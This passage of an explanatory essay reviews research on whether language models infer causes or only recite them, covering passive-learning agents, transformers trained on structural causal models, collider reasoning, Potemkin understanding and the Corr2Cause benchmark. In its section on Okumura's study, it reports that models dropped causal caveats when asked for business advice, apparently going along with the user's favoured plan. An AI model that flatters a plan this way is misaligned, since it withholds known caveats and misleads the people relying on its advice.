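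Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), tested how much can be learned passively. They built an artificial system of five variables, A to E, with a new causal graph in every episode. An expert program first set each variable in turn and observed the effect on the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best intervention. A second program, the agent, learned only to predict the expert's actions from records of these episodes.

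In the training records D never affected E, even indirectly, although the two could correlate through a confounder. An agent that had only memorised which variables are worth changing would therefore leave D alone when the goal was to raise E. The agent then acted for itself on graphs in which D was the strongest influence on E. It ran the experiments, found the new link and used it, earning close to the highest possible rewards.

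Simpler rules could also earn some reward here, so the researchers compared the agent's choices with four of them:

- repeat whichever experiment gave the goal variable its highest value;
- pick the intervention that changed the goal variable most, reversing its sign if necessary;
- follow the correlation with the goal variable;
- follow the same correlation after controlling for the other variables.

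The agent's choices matched the optimal ones significantly better than they matched any of these. Another version had ten variables, and a cue marked five as relevant. The agent learned to experiment on just those five, even when the cue marked a combination it had not seen before.

The researchers also tried a game with objects that differ in colour, shape and texture. In each episode one of these properties secretly matters, and the agent earns a reward for picking the object that is unique in that property. Before the final choice it can use a "magic wand" to change objects and see which change leads to a reward. Agents learned this game better when they also had to predict explanations, such as a sentence stating that shape mattered and that the object was uniquely square.

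Explanations helped even when the training records were confounded. In one set of records, the rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so agents could not tell from the rewards which property mattered. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape, and those that had learned to predict explanations about texture chose by texture. The information came from the explanations, which matters for language models because human text contains many sentences that name causes.

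Lampinen and colleagues also gave a text version of the game to Chinchilla, a 2022 language model trained only to predict the next word. The prompt contained four example episodes in which only two of the three properties ever mattered. Chinchilla could find and use the third property in a new episode, but only if the examples included explanations and reasoning. The researchers had picked the examples that worked best on the two familiar properties, so the test conditions were favourable.

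The work refutes the general claim that passive training cannot teach causal strategies, but it does not show that reading can replace experimenting. The agent succeeded on new graphs because it could intervene on them, and a follow-up experiment confirmed that observing them was not enough. The systems were also small, and the agents had exactly the right inputs and actions for them.

### A network that builds causal models of an artificial world

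Lampinen's agents learned a strategy for acting. In *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025) asked whether a program that only predicts text can learn causal models and reason with them. They trained a transformer from scratch on a made-up language that describes structural causal models with four variables.

Each variable in these SCMs follows the same kind of equation:

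Vⱼ = Uⱼ + wⱼⱼ + Σ wᵢⱼVᵢ (summing over i < j)

U is a little random noise, wⱼⱼ is a constant, and the other weights set how strongly earlier variables affect later ones. Each of the ten weights is −1, 0 or 1, so there are 3¹⁰ (59,049) possible SCMs, each named by a four-letter code.

The transformer read two kinds of strings. Data strings contain the code of an SCM, up to two interventions, and one noisy sample of the resulting values. Inference strings contain the code, one or two observed values and up to two interventions, followed by the correct answers to a counterfactual question. For example, suppose V₂ is V₁ plus noise, and we observe V₁ = 2.0 and V₂ = 2.3. The noise must have been 0.3, so if V₁ had been −1.0 instead, V₂ would have been −0.7.

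For 1,000 randomly chosen SCMs, the transformer saw only data strings and never an answer to a counterfactual question, so it could not have memorised the answers. When the researchers asked such questions about these SCMs, its estimates of the average were off by 0.016, compared with 2.237 for a program that always gives the same typical answer. The error was 0.017 for SCMs where it had seen both kinds of strings, so the missing examples made no difference. Butkus and Kriegeskorte conclude that the transformer had discovered each SCM from the data strings and combined it with a general method of counterfactual inference that it had learned on the others.

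They then trained linear decoders, which are simple formulas for reading a weight such as w₁₂ from the network's internal activity. Guessing would be right a third of the time. At the best layer, the decoders were right between 50% and 100% of the time, depending on the weight. The network thus carries information about the SCM that a simple formula can partly read. Since the network's answers are nearly perfect, it must hold more information than the decoders found.

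Finding such information does not prove that the network uses it, so the researchers intervened on the network itself. In the case they report, they altered activity in one layer until the decoder read w₁₂ as 1 instead of 0. The network's answers shifted to those correct for an SCM with that extra arrow. This shift is much stronger evidence than a correct answer alone, because it is hard to see why the change would have that effect if the network were looking up sentences.

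### What the text supplies that a table does not

In the artificial language, a special word marks every intervention, so the transformer never had to work out whether a value had been set or merely observed. In all 59,049 SCMs, lower-numbered variables can affect higher-numbered ones, but not the reverse. The transformer therefore had to learn whether V₁ affects V₂ and with which sign, but never whether V₂ might affect V₁ instead, which is the most important part of the question about the rooster and the sunrise.

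The same limit applies to ordinary text. A paper on a drug trial states who received the drug, that they were chosen at random, and usually a proposed mechanism. The 4,800 rows of X and Y contain none of this information. A model may have learned excellent causal reasoning from such papers and still be unable to apply it to the bare table. It could have learned to recognise that the table lacks the information it needs.

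Developers can train a network on tables instead of text. *Do-PFN* (2025) describes a transformer trained on many simulated SCMs to predict the results of interventions from observational data. At test time it needs only the observational table. But the theorem about the ladder of causation still applies to the rooster's table, so the prediction would have to depend on the causal assumptions in the training data, which come from the developers' choice of SCMs to simulate. The prediction would move towards 0.02 if most of those SCMs resembled the rooster, and towards 0.50 if most resembled the switch.

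### Comparing models with people on common effects

Language models can also be better than people at using stated causal links. In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025), Dettki, Lake and colleagues gave four models the same problems that 48 undergraduates had solved in an earlier study. Each problem involved a collider, a common effect of two causes. In one, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high socioeconomic mobility. Given some facts about a society, the students and models rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be highly urban. Other students and prompts got the links in reverse, to reduce the influence of what people already believe about cities.

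The stories do not give the strengths of the causes, so answers can be judged by their pattern but not against a single correct number. In the story of the farmer who wakes only for a rooster or a lorry, the two causes are independent until one knows that he woke. Learning that there was a lorry then makes it less likely that the rooster crowed, and learning that there was no lorry makes it more likely. Psychologists call this explaining away.

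| | Treats the causes as independent | Lowers one cause when the other is present | Raises one cause when the other is absent | Fit to a causal model (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | No | Weakly | Weakly | 0.77 |
| GPT-3.5 | No | No | Barely | 0.50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Yes | No | Strongly | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | Weakly | Strongly | 0.88 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | Clearly | Barely | 0.88 |

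The last column gives the correlation between the judgments and the predictions of a causal Bayes net, a causal graph with probabilities attached, after the researchers fitted its strengths to the judgments. GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude all came closer to the fitted net than the students did. The comparison is a little unfair to the students, because they answered with a slider that started at 50, while the researchers ran the models at their most deterministic setting.

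People tended to think, mistakenly, that one cause made the other more likely, although nothing in the stories connects them. One explanation is that people start by imagining a world in which everything is present or everything is absent, and take only a few mental steps away from it. When Dettki and colleagues added this process to the causal model, it fit people's answers better, with an average of about four steps. It also improved the fit for GPT-3.5, but not for the three better models. So people and the weakest model tended to treat causes of the same effect as going together, as one might expect from a program that learned only associations, but the other models did not.

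Newer models do better still. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025) found explaining away in 27 of 30 combinations of model and settings, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 treated the causes as perfectly independent. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) tested more than 20 models with random strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig" in place of the variable names, and with irrelevant sentences added to the prompt. The changes affected many models, though asking them to reason step by step often helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same pattern of answers in all eight conditions.

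This is the closest thing so far to a test of Pearl's prediction. The stories about weather, economics and sociology share one causal structure, and no model's judgments differed significantly between them. Recall of facts cannot explain good answers about random strings. Pearl could reply that every prompt spelled out the causal links, so the task did not require a model to detect that two stories have the same structure.

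Following the stated links so closely also has a drawback. Most models treated the stated causes as nearly the whole explanation, while people left room for causes that the story didn't mention. The models' approach looks like better reasoning on these problems, but in real data an unmentioned cause is often the confounder that produced the correlation, and a reasoner who ignores it will mistake that correlation for causation.

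On other tasks, people and models seem more alike. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared 142 people with 46 models on everyday causal reasoning. People were right 71% of the time, and both groups made similar errors when seemingly arbitrary details of the wording changed. The paper treats both groups' reasoning as graded pattern matching. If that is right, sensitivity to wording is poor evidence that models lack something people have, but calling a model's causal reasoning human-like is also weaker praise.

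### Predictions for the rooster test

When the names are familiar, a model that has learned to reason and one that recites should both be right about roosters and barometers. They should differ only on relations that texts rarely state, where a model that knows how the things involved work should still be able to infer the effect. The results from OLMo are evidence against this ability, at least in small models.

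If models learn causal reasoning from text, their scores should hold up when testers reword the items or replace the names with invented ones or random strings. Scores should fall mainly when a problem needs more steps. After fine-tuning, they should also hold up on items unlike the training examples.

The view's prediction for raw data depends on how much models are thought to learn from text. On a modest version, they learn to reason from stated causal links and marked interventions. Such a model would use a note that an experimenter had set X at random, but it might misjudge the table of 4,800 rows without that note. On a bolder version, models also learn, from statistics textbooks and the methods sections of papers, to recognize when data are insufficient. A model should then answer "cannot tell" when given only the table, and conclude that X raises the probability of Y once it learns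 that X was set at random.

The bolder version predicts that a model won't recommend cutting something just because it correlates with the damage, even when the records are unfamiliar and nobody mentions causes. The argument from training is weakest here, because people often commit the post hoc fallacy in print, and a program that predicts their writing well has to reproduce it.

An exchange with GPT-4 that Kıcıman and colleagues published contains both behaviours. A toy shop had sold $13,000 of toys in December, after buying a new advertisement, and about $10,000 in each of the months around it. Asked whether the advertisement was responsible, GPT-4 pointed to the holiday season and recommended showing the old and new versions to two groups of customers. The owner then ran the old version in a newspaper and the new one online, and sold $4,500 of toys to the newspaper readers and $6,000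 to the online readers. The owner asked what to do in March, without mentioning causes. GPT-4 recommended the new advertisement because it had earned $500 more after costs, and did not point out that newspaper readers and online readers are different people.

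## The view that models know the principle but do not reliably use it

In the toy-shop exchange, GPT-4 raised a rival explanation when the owner asked about a cause, but not when the owner asked only what to do next. Someone who thinks models recite can call the first answer a familiar phrase, while someone who thinks they reason can call the second a slip. People who hold a third view count both answers as evidence of what models have learned. They think models understand the distinction between correlation and causation well enough to explain it and often to apply it, but that whether models apply it depends on how a question is worded and whether an easier answer is available.

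### Why stating a rule and applying it can come apart

A model can state the rule just by continuing a text in a familiar way. The sentence "correlation is not causation" is common in writing about statistics, and a question containing the words "correlation" and "cause" is enough to make a model produce it.

Applying the rule takes longer than reciting it, and someone who can recite it can still fail at any of several steps. Suppose a city finds that library branches with more security guards lose more books, and the council asks how many guards to employ next year. The question doesn't mention causes, so an adviser first has to notice that the answer depends on how guards affect losses. The adviser then has to think of other explanations for the pattern. Busy branches may have both more guards and more thefts, or branches may hire guards after a run of thefts. Finally, the adviser has to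 check the records, for example by comparing branches with similar numbers of visitors or by looking up when each guard started.

A model can also reach an answer more quickly without applying the principle. When a question uses familiar names, the model can rely on remembered facts, such as that guards deter thieves. It can also guess the direction of causation from the order in which a text mentions two events, because writers often put the cause first. These shortcuts often give the right answer, which would explain why training favours them.

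Experiments support only part of this account. Models' answers changed when researchers varied the order of events, the fit between a story and common knowledge, or whether a question mentioned causation. The claim that models produce the maxim easily because it is common is an inference from other tasks. The claim that a quick answer overrides a slower one inside the model is conjecture, since none of the experiments described below examined a model's internal computation.

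The inference about frequency draws on *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which compared common and rare versions of equally complex tasks. GPT-4 translated English into the usual form of Pig Latin, a children's word game, with 42% accuracy, and into a rare form with 23%. It decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that rare tasks are harder for models, not that models cannot do them. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) found that OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 often did better, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. By analogy, explaining what is wrong with the rooster argument is a common task, and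 finding the same flaw in a new table is a rare one.

Models also fail to carry out rules that they have just stated or read. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls this the knowing-doing gap. A model describes a correct algorithm and then makes mistakes following it, mostly when a variable's value changes between steps. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), researchers told Llama-3.1-70B how to decide whether every number in a list is positive: start with "true", read from left to right, and switch to "false" at the first number that is not positive. The instruction helped with short and medium lists, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones. An ordinary computer program could follow these steps and keep track of the values, but it could not think of the rival explanations for the library's losses.

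*KLEAR* (2026), a set of questions in Korean, more directly separates missing knowledge from failure to apply it. Its questions need the same knowledge but demand progressively more application. Even with that knowledge in the prompt, the eight models tested scored between 62.7% and 94.3% on the most demanding questions. Adding statements about how to apply the knowledge raised every model's score, by 2.9 to 15.3 points.

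The gap may be closing in stronger models. In a market game from *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy about 30% of the time and almost never carried one out. GPT-5-mini acted correctly more often, and in one of the five conditions it carried out a correct strategy as often as it described one. *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026), a study of models playing Minecraft, found that the best models are rapidly getting better at applying what they know. Their larger remaining weakness was identifying what they needed to find out. In the library example, the equivalent is noticing that the council's question is about causes.

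### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure the gap between explaining a concept and using it. It argues that a short exam can show that a person understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few good questions will expose the mistake.

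"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines a keystone as the smallest set of questions that a person can answer all correctly only if they understand the concept. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages of legend, if it answers every keystone question correctly but gets some other question about the concept wrong. A human exam is therefore a valid test for a model only if models misunderstand concepts in the ways people do.

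To test whether models knew a concept, the researchers asked them to define it. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models then had to say whether given examples fitted a concept, produce examples under certain constraints, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit. In one case GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not follow it, and then recognised that they did not rhyme.

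Models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, its failure rates in using that concept averaged 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for producing examples and 0.40 for editing. The classification rate is scaled so that 1 equals random guessing, which means that at 0.55 models got about 28% of those yes-or-no questions wrong.

These failures could come from a consistent but mistaken idea of a concept, or from inconsistent use of it. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce an example of a concept and then, in a separate query, to judge whether it was one. GPT-4o's inconsistency score, on the same kind of scale, was 0.64, not much better than guessing, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.03 and 0.04. DeepSeek-R1's answers were nearly always consistent, but its failure rates on the three tasks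 were still between 0.39 and 0.52. That looks more like a consistent misunderstanding than a principle the model knows but does not reliably use.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, disputes the measure. Its author points out that students also memorise definitions they cannot apply, and that the study has no human baseline. The author also finds it odd that the examples of psychological biases included 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Suspecting that the study doubled its error rates to make them look bigger, the author halves all of them. But according to the original table, only the classification rates were doubled, so the 40% failure rates for producing and editing examples should not be halved.

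Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. When they also required several correct classifications before crediting a model with a concept, its later answers improved only modestly. They also listed mistakes that, in their judgement, no person who understood the concept would make. But hand-picked mistakes can't replace a human baseline, and none of the study's three subject areas was causal inference. The study gives a good reason not to treat a model's definition of "confounder" as evidence that it can spot one, but it does not show how often models fail to spot them.

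### Rules written as programs

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) applied the idea to newer models, using rules that a computer can check. The researchers took 400 puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test in which the solver works out a hidden rule from a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, then applies it to a new grid. Five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved between 63% and 89% of the puzzles. The researchers then asked the models to use each rule in five other ways: write it as a program, judge whether new pairs follow it, invent a pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output to an input. The models managed all five for only 21% to 58% of the puzzles.

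Part of the drop occurs simply because passing five tests is harder than passing one. A more informative comparison used 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had earlier passed every test. The model failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when asked for each of the five uses once, and in 20.2% when asked for a single use five times. Ordinary variation between attempts therefore caused most of the unreliability on these puzzles, and changing the kind of question added about five percentage points.

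Beger and colleagues also report that models often contradict rules they have written correctly. When a model wrote a correct program but gave a wrong answer to another question about the same puzzle, the program and answer agreed only 21.1% of the time. Low agreement is partly expected, because a wrong answer must contradict a program that handles the case correctly. Still, the result shows that most of these mistakes did not come from writing down the wrong rule. The models answered each question in a fresh conversation, without seeing their own program, and most ran at low reasoning effort.

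Writing the program was among the hardest of the five uses, although the researchers also checked it more thoroughly than the others. For the maxim about correlation, stating the rule is easier than applying it. This is probably because many texts contain the maxim, while a solver has to work out the rule of a new puzzle. If so, models' ability to state the maxim is weak evidence of how well they understand it.

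### Event order as a sign of cause

The experiments so far did not involve causes. In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could infer causes from descriptions of events they had never encountered. They invented 100 events, named event1 to event100, and created a causal graph linking them. They used the graph to generate data sets of 40,000 short scenarios that described relations between the events without stating what caused what. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 models (from 2023) on these scenarios.

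In the first experiment, the scenarios reported only which event happened earlier. One copy of the smallest model, which has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), received sentences that put the earlier event first, such as "event7 preceded event12". Another received sentences that put the later event first, such as "event12 followed event7". For pairs in which the earlier event was the cause, the researchers checked which statement the model gave the highest probability: that the first event caused the second, that the second caused the first, or that there was no causal relation. They worded the correct statement in two ways, "event7 causes event12" and "event12 is caused by event7".

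| Order of mention in training | Correct when the test statement names the cause first | Correct when it names the effect first |
|---|---|---|
| Cause first | 92.59% | 1.85% |
| Effect first | 0% | 100% |

The model had learned which event was named first and ignored what the sentence said about time. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions also relied on the order of mention.

Even the 92.59% measures only how often answers matched the hidden graph, not whether the reasoning was valid, since event7 coming before event12 does not justify the conclusion that it caused event12. The scoring may also have exaggerated the effect of word order, because it used the probability of the event number at the end of each statement. A model trained on text where "event7" is often followed by "event12" will assign a high probability to 12 after 7, whatever verb comes between them.

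Joshi and colleagues then mixed the two orders in the training sentences. Having just 10% of the sentences in the other order was enough to weaken the shortcut. With the order fully randomised, the smallest model made some sound inferences:

- From "X preceded Y", it concluded that Y did not cause X in 76.85% of cases, where guessing would give 50%.
- From statements that X and Y happened in different places, it concluded that neither caused the other in 84.5% of cases, where guessing would give 33.3%.
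- From counterfactuals such as "if X had not happened, Y would not have happened", it concluded that X caused Y in only 28.7% of cases, where guessing would give 33.3%.

The counterfactuals came closest to saying outright that X was a cause, and larger models did no better than chance on them either.

Randomising the order also exposed the post hoc fallacy. After learning that X came before Y, the models concluded that X caused Y more often than chance. The error rate rose with model size, even though larger models usually make fewer mistakes. Larger models may have learned this habit more thoroughly from human writing, where it is common, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

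Further fine-tuning that included explicit statements about some pairs, such as "event10 can cause event12" and "event6 does not cause event8", reduced the fallacy. For pairs without such a statement, the model then chose "no causal relation" more often than "X causes Y". That is some improvement, but the model may only have swapped one default answer for another, because the choices did not include "cannot tell" and all of these test pairs were causes and effects.

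Joshi and colleagues concluded that language models may not infer much causal knowledge beyond what their training text states, a conclusion closer to the recital view. Only if Llama 2 could explain the post hoc fallacy when asked, which they did not test, would their results fit the view that models know the principle but do not reliably use it. The setting was also unusual, because the model had to recall facts from fine-tuning instead of reading them in a prompt. *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (2025) tested for the same shortcut by asking models about real events in two forms, "Does A cause B?" and "Is B caused by A?", and the answers were reasonably consistent.

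### Stories told backwards and stories that defy common sense

In *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) presented events to models as stories. They started from a chain such as "art exhibition → wine tasting → charity fundraiser" and had a model write a sentence for each link. Some stories followed the order of the chain. Others began at the end, with the fundraiser made possible by the wine tasting, which resulted from the exhibition. Graduate students who read samples of the stories reconstructed the chain correctly about 98% of the time.

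GPT-4o did very well when the story told events in causal order. Its accuracy dropped when the story told them in reverse, and dropped further as the causal chains grew towards 20 events. Asking it to reason step by step or showing it worked examples made little difference.

Other stories contradicted common knowledge. In one, a stressful job leads to a lack of sleep, which makes a woman unusually cheerful, and her happiness improves her thinking. Asked whether, in this story, the stressful job led to her happiness, a careful reader says yes. For a larger test, the researchers took chains from CauseNet, a database of causal claims collected from the web. They had GPT-4o turn the chains into stories, or joined together the original web sentences. GPT-4o then answered questions about pairs of events:

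| Stories | Asked directly | Asked to reason step by step | Answers taken from a chain the model built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-4o, no conflict with common knowledge | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Written by GPT-4o, conflict | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| Web sentences, no conflict | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Web sentences, conflict | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

For the last column, the researchers asked GPT-4o to arrange all the events of the story in one causal chain, then read the answers off that chain themselves. This also removed the disadvantage of stories told backwards. But when they gave GPT-4o its own chain together with a backwards story and asked the questions again, the improvement disappeared. Yamin and colleagues conjecture that building the chain makes the model work through the whole story, and that seeing the story again leads it to use the shortcut again.

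GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models have largely overcome at least the first problem. GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, did about equally well on forward and backward stories, and did much better than the older models on stories that conflict with common knowledge.

### What the better answers show

GPT-4o read the same stories in both versions of the task, and only the instructions differed. If it could only retrieve facts from its training text, it should have failed both times, because the stories contradicted those facts, for example by having a stressful job lead to happiness. But when asked for the whole causal chain, GPT-4o put the events in the right order in nearly every case. It could therefore get the necessary information from the story, but did not use it when asked directly. This is what one would expect if models can follow a causal account but sometimes take a shortcut.

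A sceptic can reply that the stories state every causal link outright, with phrases such as "led to" and "because of", so putting the links in order is reading comprehension. The researchers, not the model, then derived the answers from the resulting chain. On this reading, GPT-4o repeated information from the prompt instead of from its training text. The stories also never present a mere correlation, so a model could understand them perfectly and still mistake correlation for causation.

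The instructions may also have helped. They required a single chain containing every event, which ruled out answering that two events were unconnected, the answer common knowledge suggests for the conflicting pairs. This alone cannot explain a score of 93.2%, because a random order would get only about half of the pairs right. But it may explain part of the gain, since asking for a graph did not significantly improve results on stories with branching causes.

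The sceptic is right that the experiment does not reveal a hidden ability to infer causes from data. But it does count against the simplest form of the recital view, in which every causal answer is a stored fact. Pearl's "salad" version of that view is still consistent with the result, because a model could have learned from many other texts to turn phrases like "led to" into causal arrows.

### Whether a reminder is enough

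The most direct test of this view on recent models uses correlations instead of stated causes. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) wrote six short business cases in which a correlation was not enough to establish a cause. In one, firms that had adopted AI had labour costs 15% lower on average, but they might have differed from the others in size and industry. Each case had two versions, one asking for an academic examination "from the perspective of causal relationships" and the other asking for management advice. Okumura ran each version ten times on each of four models (GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6).

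A response counted as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as a confounder or reverse causation. In the academic version, each model was cautious in 91.7% to 100% of its responses. When the prompt gave the same statistics but asked for advice, the range fell to 6.7% to 18.3%. Nearly all the cautious advice came from one case, which asked how the company should judge the matter. In the other five cases, which asked for help with a proposal or an explanation, only 1 of 200 responses was cautious.

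Okumura then ran the advice version again and followed each answer with one sentence: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." This added no facts and named no particular problem. Afterwards, 73.3% of Gemini's responses were cautious, as were 93.3% to 100% of the other models'. The models could already produce the objections, but the advice version had not prompted them to. Okumura suspects that training models to be helpful makes them go along with the plan a user seems to favour, but the experiment did not vary their training.

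The study is limited as a rooster test because caution was the right response in all six cases. A model that warned about confounders whenever the word "causal" appeared would score perfectly, since the scoring rules counted even the remark that there may be confounders as specific enough. Adding a case in which a coin toss had decided which firms adopted AI would show whether a model does this. The study is also small, and Claude Opus 4.7 graded all the responses, including its own. Okumura graded 50 of its responses without seeing the scores Claude had given, and agreed with 90% of them.

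### What would count against this view

Supporters of this view need to say in advance what counts as a lapse. Otherwise, they could put every success down to knowledge and every failure down to a lapse, and no result could prove them wrong. A reasonable standard is to count a failure as a lapse only if the same model succeeds on the same material after a cue that adds no information, such as Okumura's reminder.

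If models know the principle but do not reliably use it, they should do well when a tester asks directly what follows from stated correlations, as in Corr2Cause, even if the variables have invented names. Their mistakes should occur mostly where the order of mention or a familiar name suggests the wrong answer. Asked directly about the 4,800 rows of X and Y, a model should answer correctly both with and without the note that an experimenter set X at random. If in both cases it repeats the disclaimer that correlation does not imply causation, it does not know the principle.

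If this view is right, the gap between what models know and what they do should be widest when nobody mentions causes, for instance when a user wants a budget or a summary of a study. A model that has to find a cause by experiment should be able to describe a good control when asked, but may leave it out when simply told to get a result. Training should take relatively few examples, since it would only have to trigger an ability the model already has, and the improvement should carry over to problems unlike those examples. If models need thousands of worked examples and improve only on similar problems, they probably did not know the principle before training.

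## Whether models can work out causes from stated correlations

Some tests state correlations between variables with meaningless names and require the model to work out what causes what. A model that can state the difference between correlation and causation but often fails to apply it unprompted should do well on these tests, because the questions are explicitly about causes. Models from 2023 scored little better than chance. Reasoning models from 2025 and 2026 score far higher, although in some studies the prompt specified the method, and on one well-known test a simple statistical program scores nearly as high.

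### How Corr2Cause turns graphs into questions

Zhijing Jin, Jiarui Liu and colleagues presented Corr2Cause in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, a paper at the 2024 machine-learning conference ICLR. They wrote a program that lists all 6,325 structurally different causal graphs with two to six variables and no loops. The program sorts these into 2,376 groups of Markov equivalent graphs, which imply the same correlations and independences.

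For each group, the program writes a premise that lists the correlations and independences, such as "A is independent of B given C". It then writes hypotheses about each pair of variables. A hypothesis may state that one variable causes the other directly, that it does so indirectly, or that the two share a common cause or a common effect.

A hypothesis is valid if it holds in every graph of the group, and invalid if it fails in any of them. This is a precise version of the maxim that correlation does not imply causation. If the premise states only that A correlates with B, then "A directly causes B" is invalid, because B might cause A instead. But "invalid" covers both hypotheses that the evidence rules out and those it leaves open, so a model can confuse "no" with "cannot tell" without losing marks.

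Few items are as simple as that one. Only 12 of the 207,972 items have two variables, while 198,630 have six, and the average premise is over 400 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. A model can therefore score low because it makes mistakes in long deductions, even if it can distinguish correlation from causation.

The answers also depend on two assumptions. Each premise begins by describing a "closed system", which rules out hidden variables. The other assumption, called faithfulness, is that variables are independent only when the graph's structure implies it, never because two effects cancel exactly.

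### One item, with and without hidden causes

*Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which A correlates with C, B correlates with C, and A is independent of B. The hypothesis is that A directly causes C.

The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, is a standard method for recovering causal graphs from independences. It solves the item as follows:

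1. Connect every pair of variables with a line: A–B, A–C and B–C.
2. Remove the line between any two variables that are independent, either outright or once other variables are fixed. A and B are independent, which leaves A–C–B.
3. Look for colliders. If C caused both A and B, or lay on a chain between them, then A and B would correlate. They don't, so both arrows must point into C: A → C ← B.
4. Give a direction to any remaining line if the opposite direction would create a loop or a collider that step 3 would have found. Here no lines remain.

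Only one graph fits, so the hypothesis is valid. The assumptions, especially the one about hidden variables, make it possible to draw this causal conclusion from correlations without an experiment or a record of which event came first.

The farmer who wakes only when a rooster crows or a lorry passes fits this item exactly, with crowing as A, the lorry as B and waking as C. Suppose his neighbour sleeps through crowing but wakes if the morning is bright or a lorry passes. Half of all mornings are bright, and a lorry passes on half of the bright mornings and half of the dull ones. The rooster crows on 90% of bright mornings and 10% of dull ones.

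The neighbour then wakes on 95% of mornings when the rooster crows and 55% of mornings when it doesn't. Lorries also correlate with his waking, and the crowing is independent of the lorries, so every statement in the premise is true of him. But the crowing doesn't wake him. The premise leaves out a confounder, the brightness of the morning. If someone silenced the rooster, he would still wake on 75% of mornings, as often as he would if it crowed every day.

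Without the closed-system assumption, we can still draw the weaker conclusion that C causes neither A nor B. If the neighbour's waking made the rooster crow, lorries would also make it crow by waking him, and A and B would correlate.

A model that answers "valid" has therefore followed an assumption stated in the item. With real data, the same answer would often be wrong. Jin, Liu and colleagues leave hidden confounders to future work, so Corr2Cause does not test whether a model changes its answer when this assumption is missing. One could test this by deleting the sentence about the closed system.

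### The results of 2023

Jin, Liu and colleagues tested seventeen models, the newest of which was GPT-4 as of April 2023. About 85% of the test hypotheses are invalid, so a program that always answers "invalid" would be about 85% accurate. The main measure is therefore the F1 score, given here in percent. It combines precision (the share of accepted hypotheses that are valid) with recall (the share of valid hypotheses that the model accepts).

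Guessing by coin toss gives an F1 score of 20.4. GPT-4 scored 29.1, and the highest score was 33.4, from BART MNLI, a small model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accepting every hypothesis is a stronger baseline than a coin toss. One version of GPT-3 did this and scored 26.4, less than three points below GPT-4. About four in five of the hypotheses GPT-4 accepted did not follow from the premise.

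The researchers then fine-tuned seventeen models on more than 200,000 items, and most of the scores rose sharply. To see what the models had learned, the researchers either reworded the hypotheses in the test items or reversed the alphabet, so that A, B and C became Z, Y and X. Neither change affects the logic.

| Fine-tuned model | Original items (F1) | Reworded hypotheses (F1) | Renamed variables (F1) |
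|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large MNLI | 94.7 | 55.5 | 67.9 |
| GPT2-Large | 94.3 | 56.0 | 32.0 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.9 | 52.2 | 49.5 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 85.5 | 65.0 | 47.0 |

Renaming the variables would not affect a model that had learned the rule. GPT2-Large lost 62 points from renaming, the largest drop, and ended up close to the score for accepting every hypothesis. One cue may be the order of the variables, because the program that builds the graphs draws arrows only from earlier variables to later ones. If the letters follow that order, a model can learn to reject any hypothesis in which a later letter causes an earlier one, which leads to errors when the alphabet is reversed.

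RoBERTa-Large MNLI still scored 67.9 after renaming, far above chance. Its losses were mostly on indirect causes, where it now missed more than two thirds of the valid hypotheses. Much of what it had learned about the task apparently depended on the letters, but some of it did not.

These results fit the recital view better than the alternatives, but they describe models from 2023 and earlier. They also fit poorly with the view that models know the principle and merely fail to use it, since the models failed even when asked directly about causes.

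### Supplying the algorithm one step at a time

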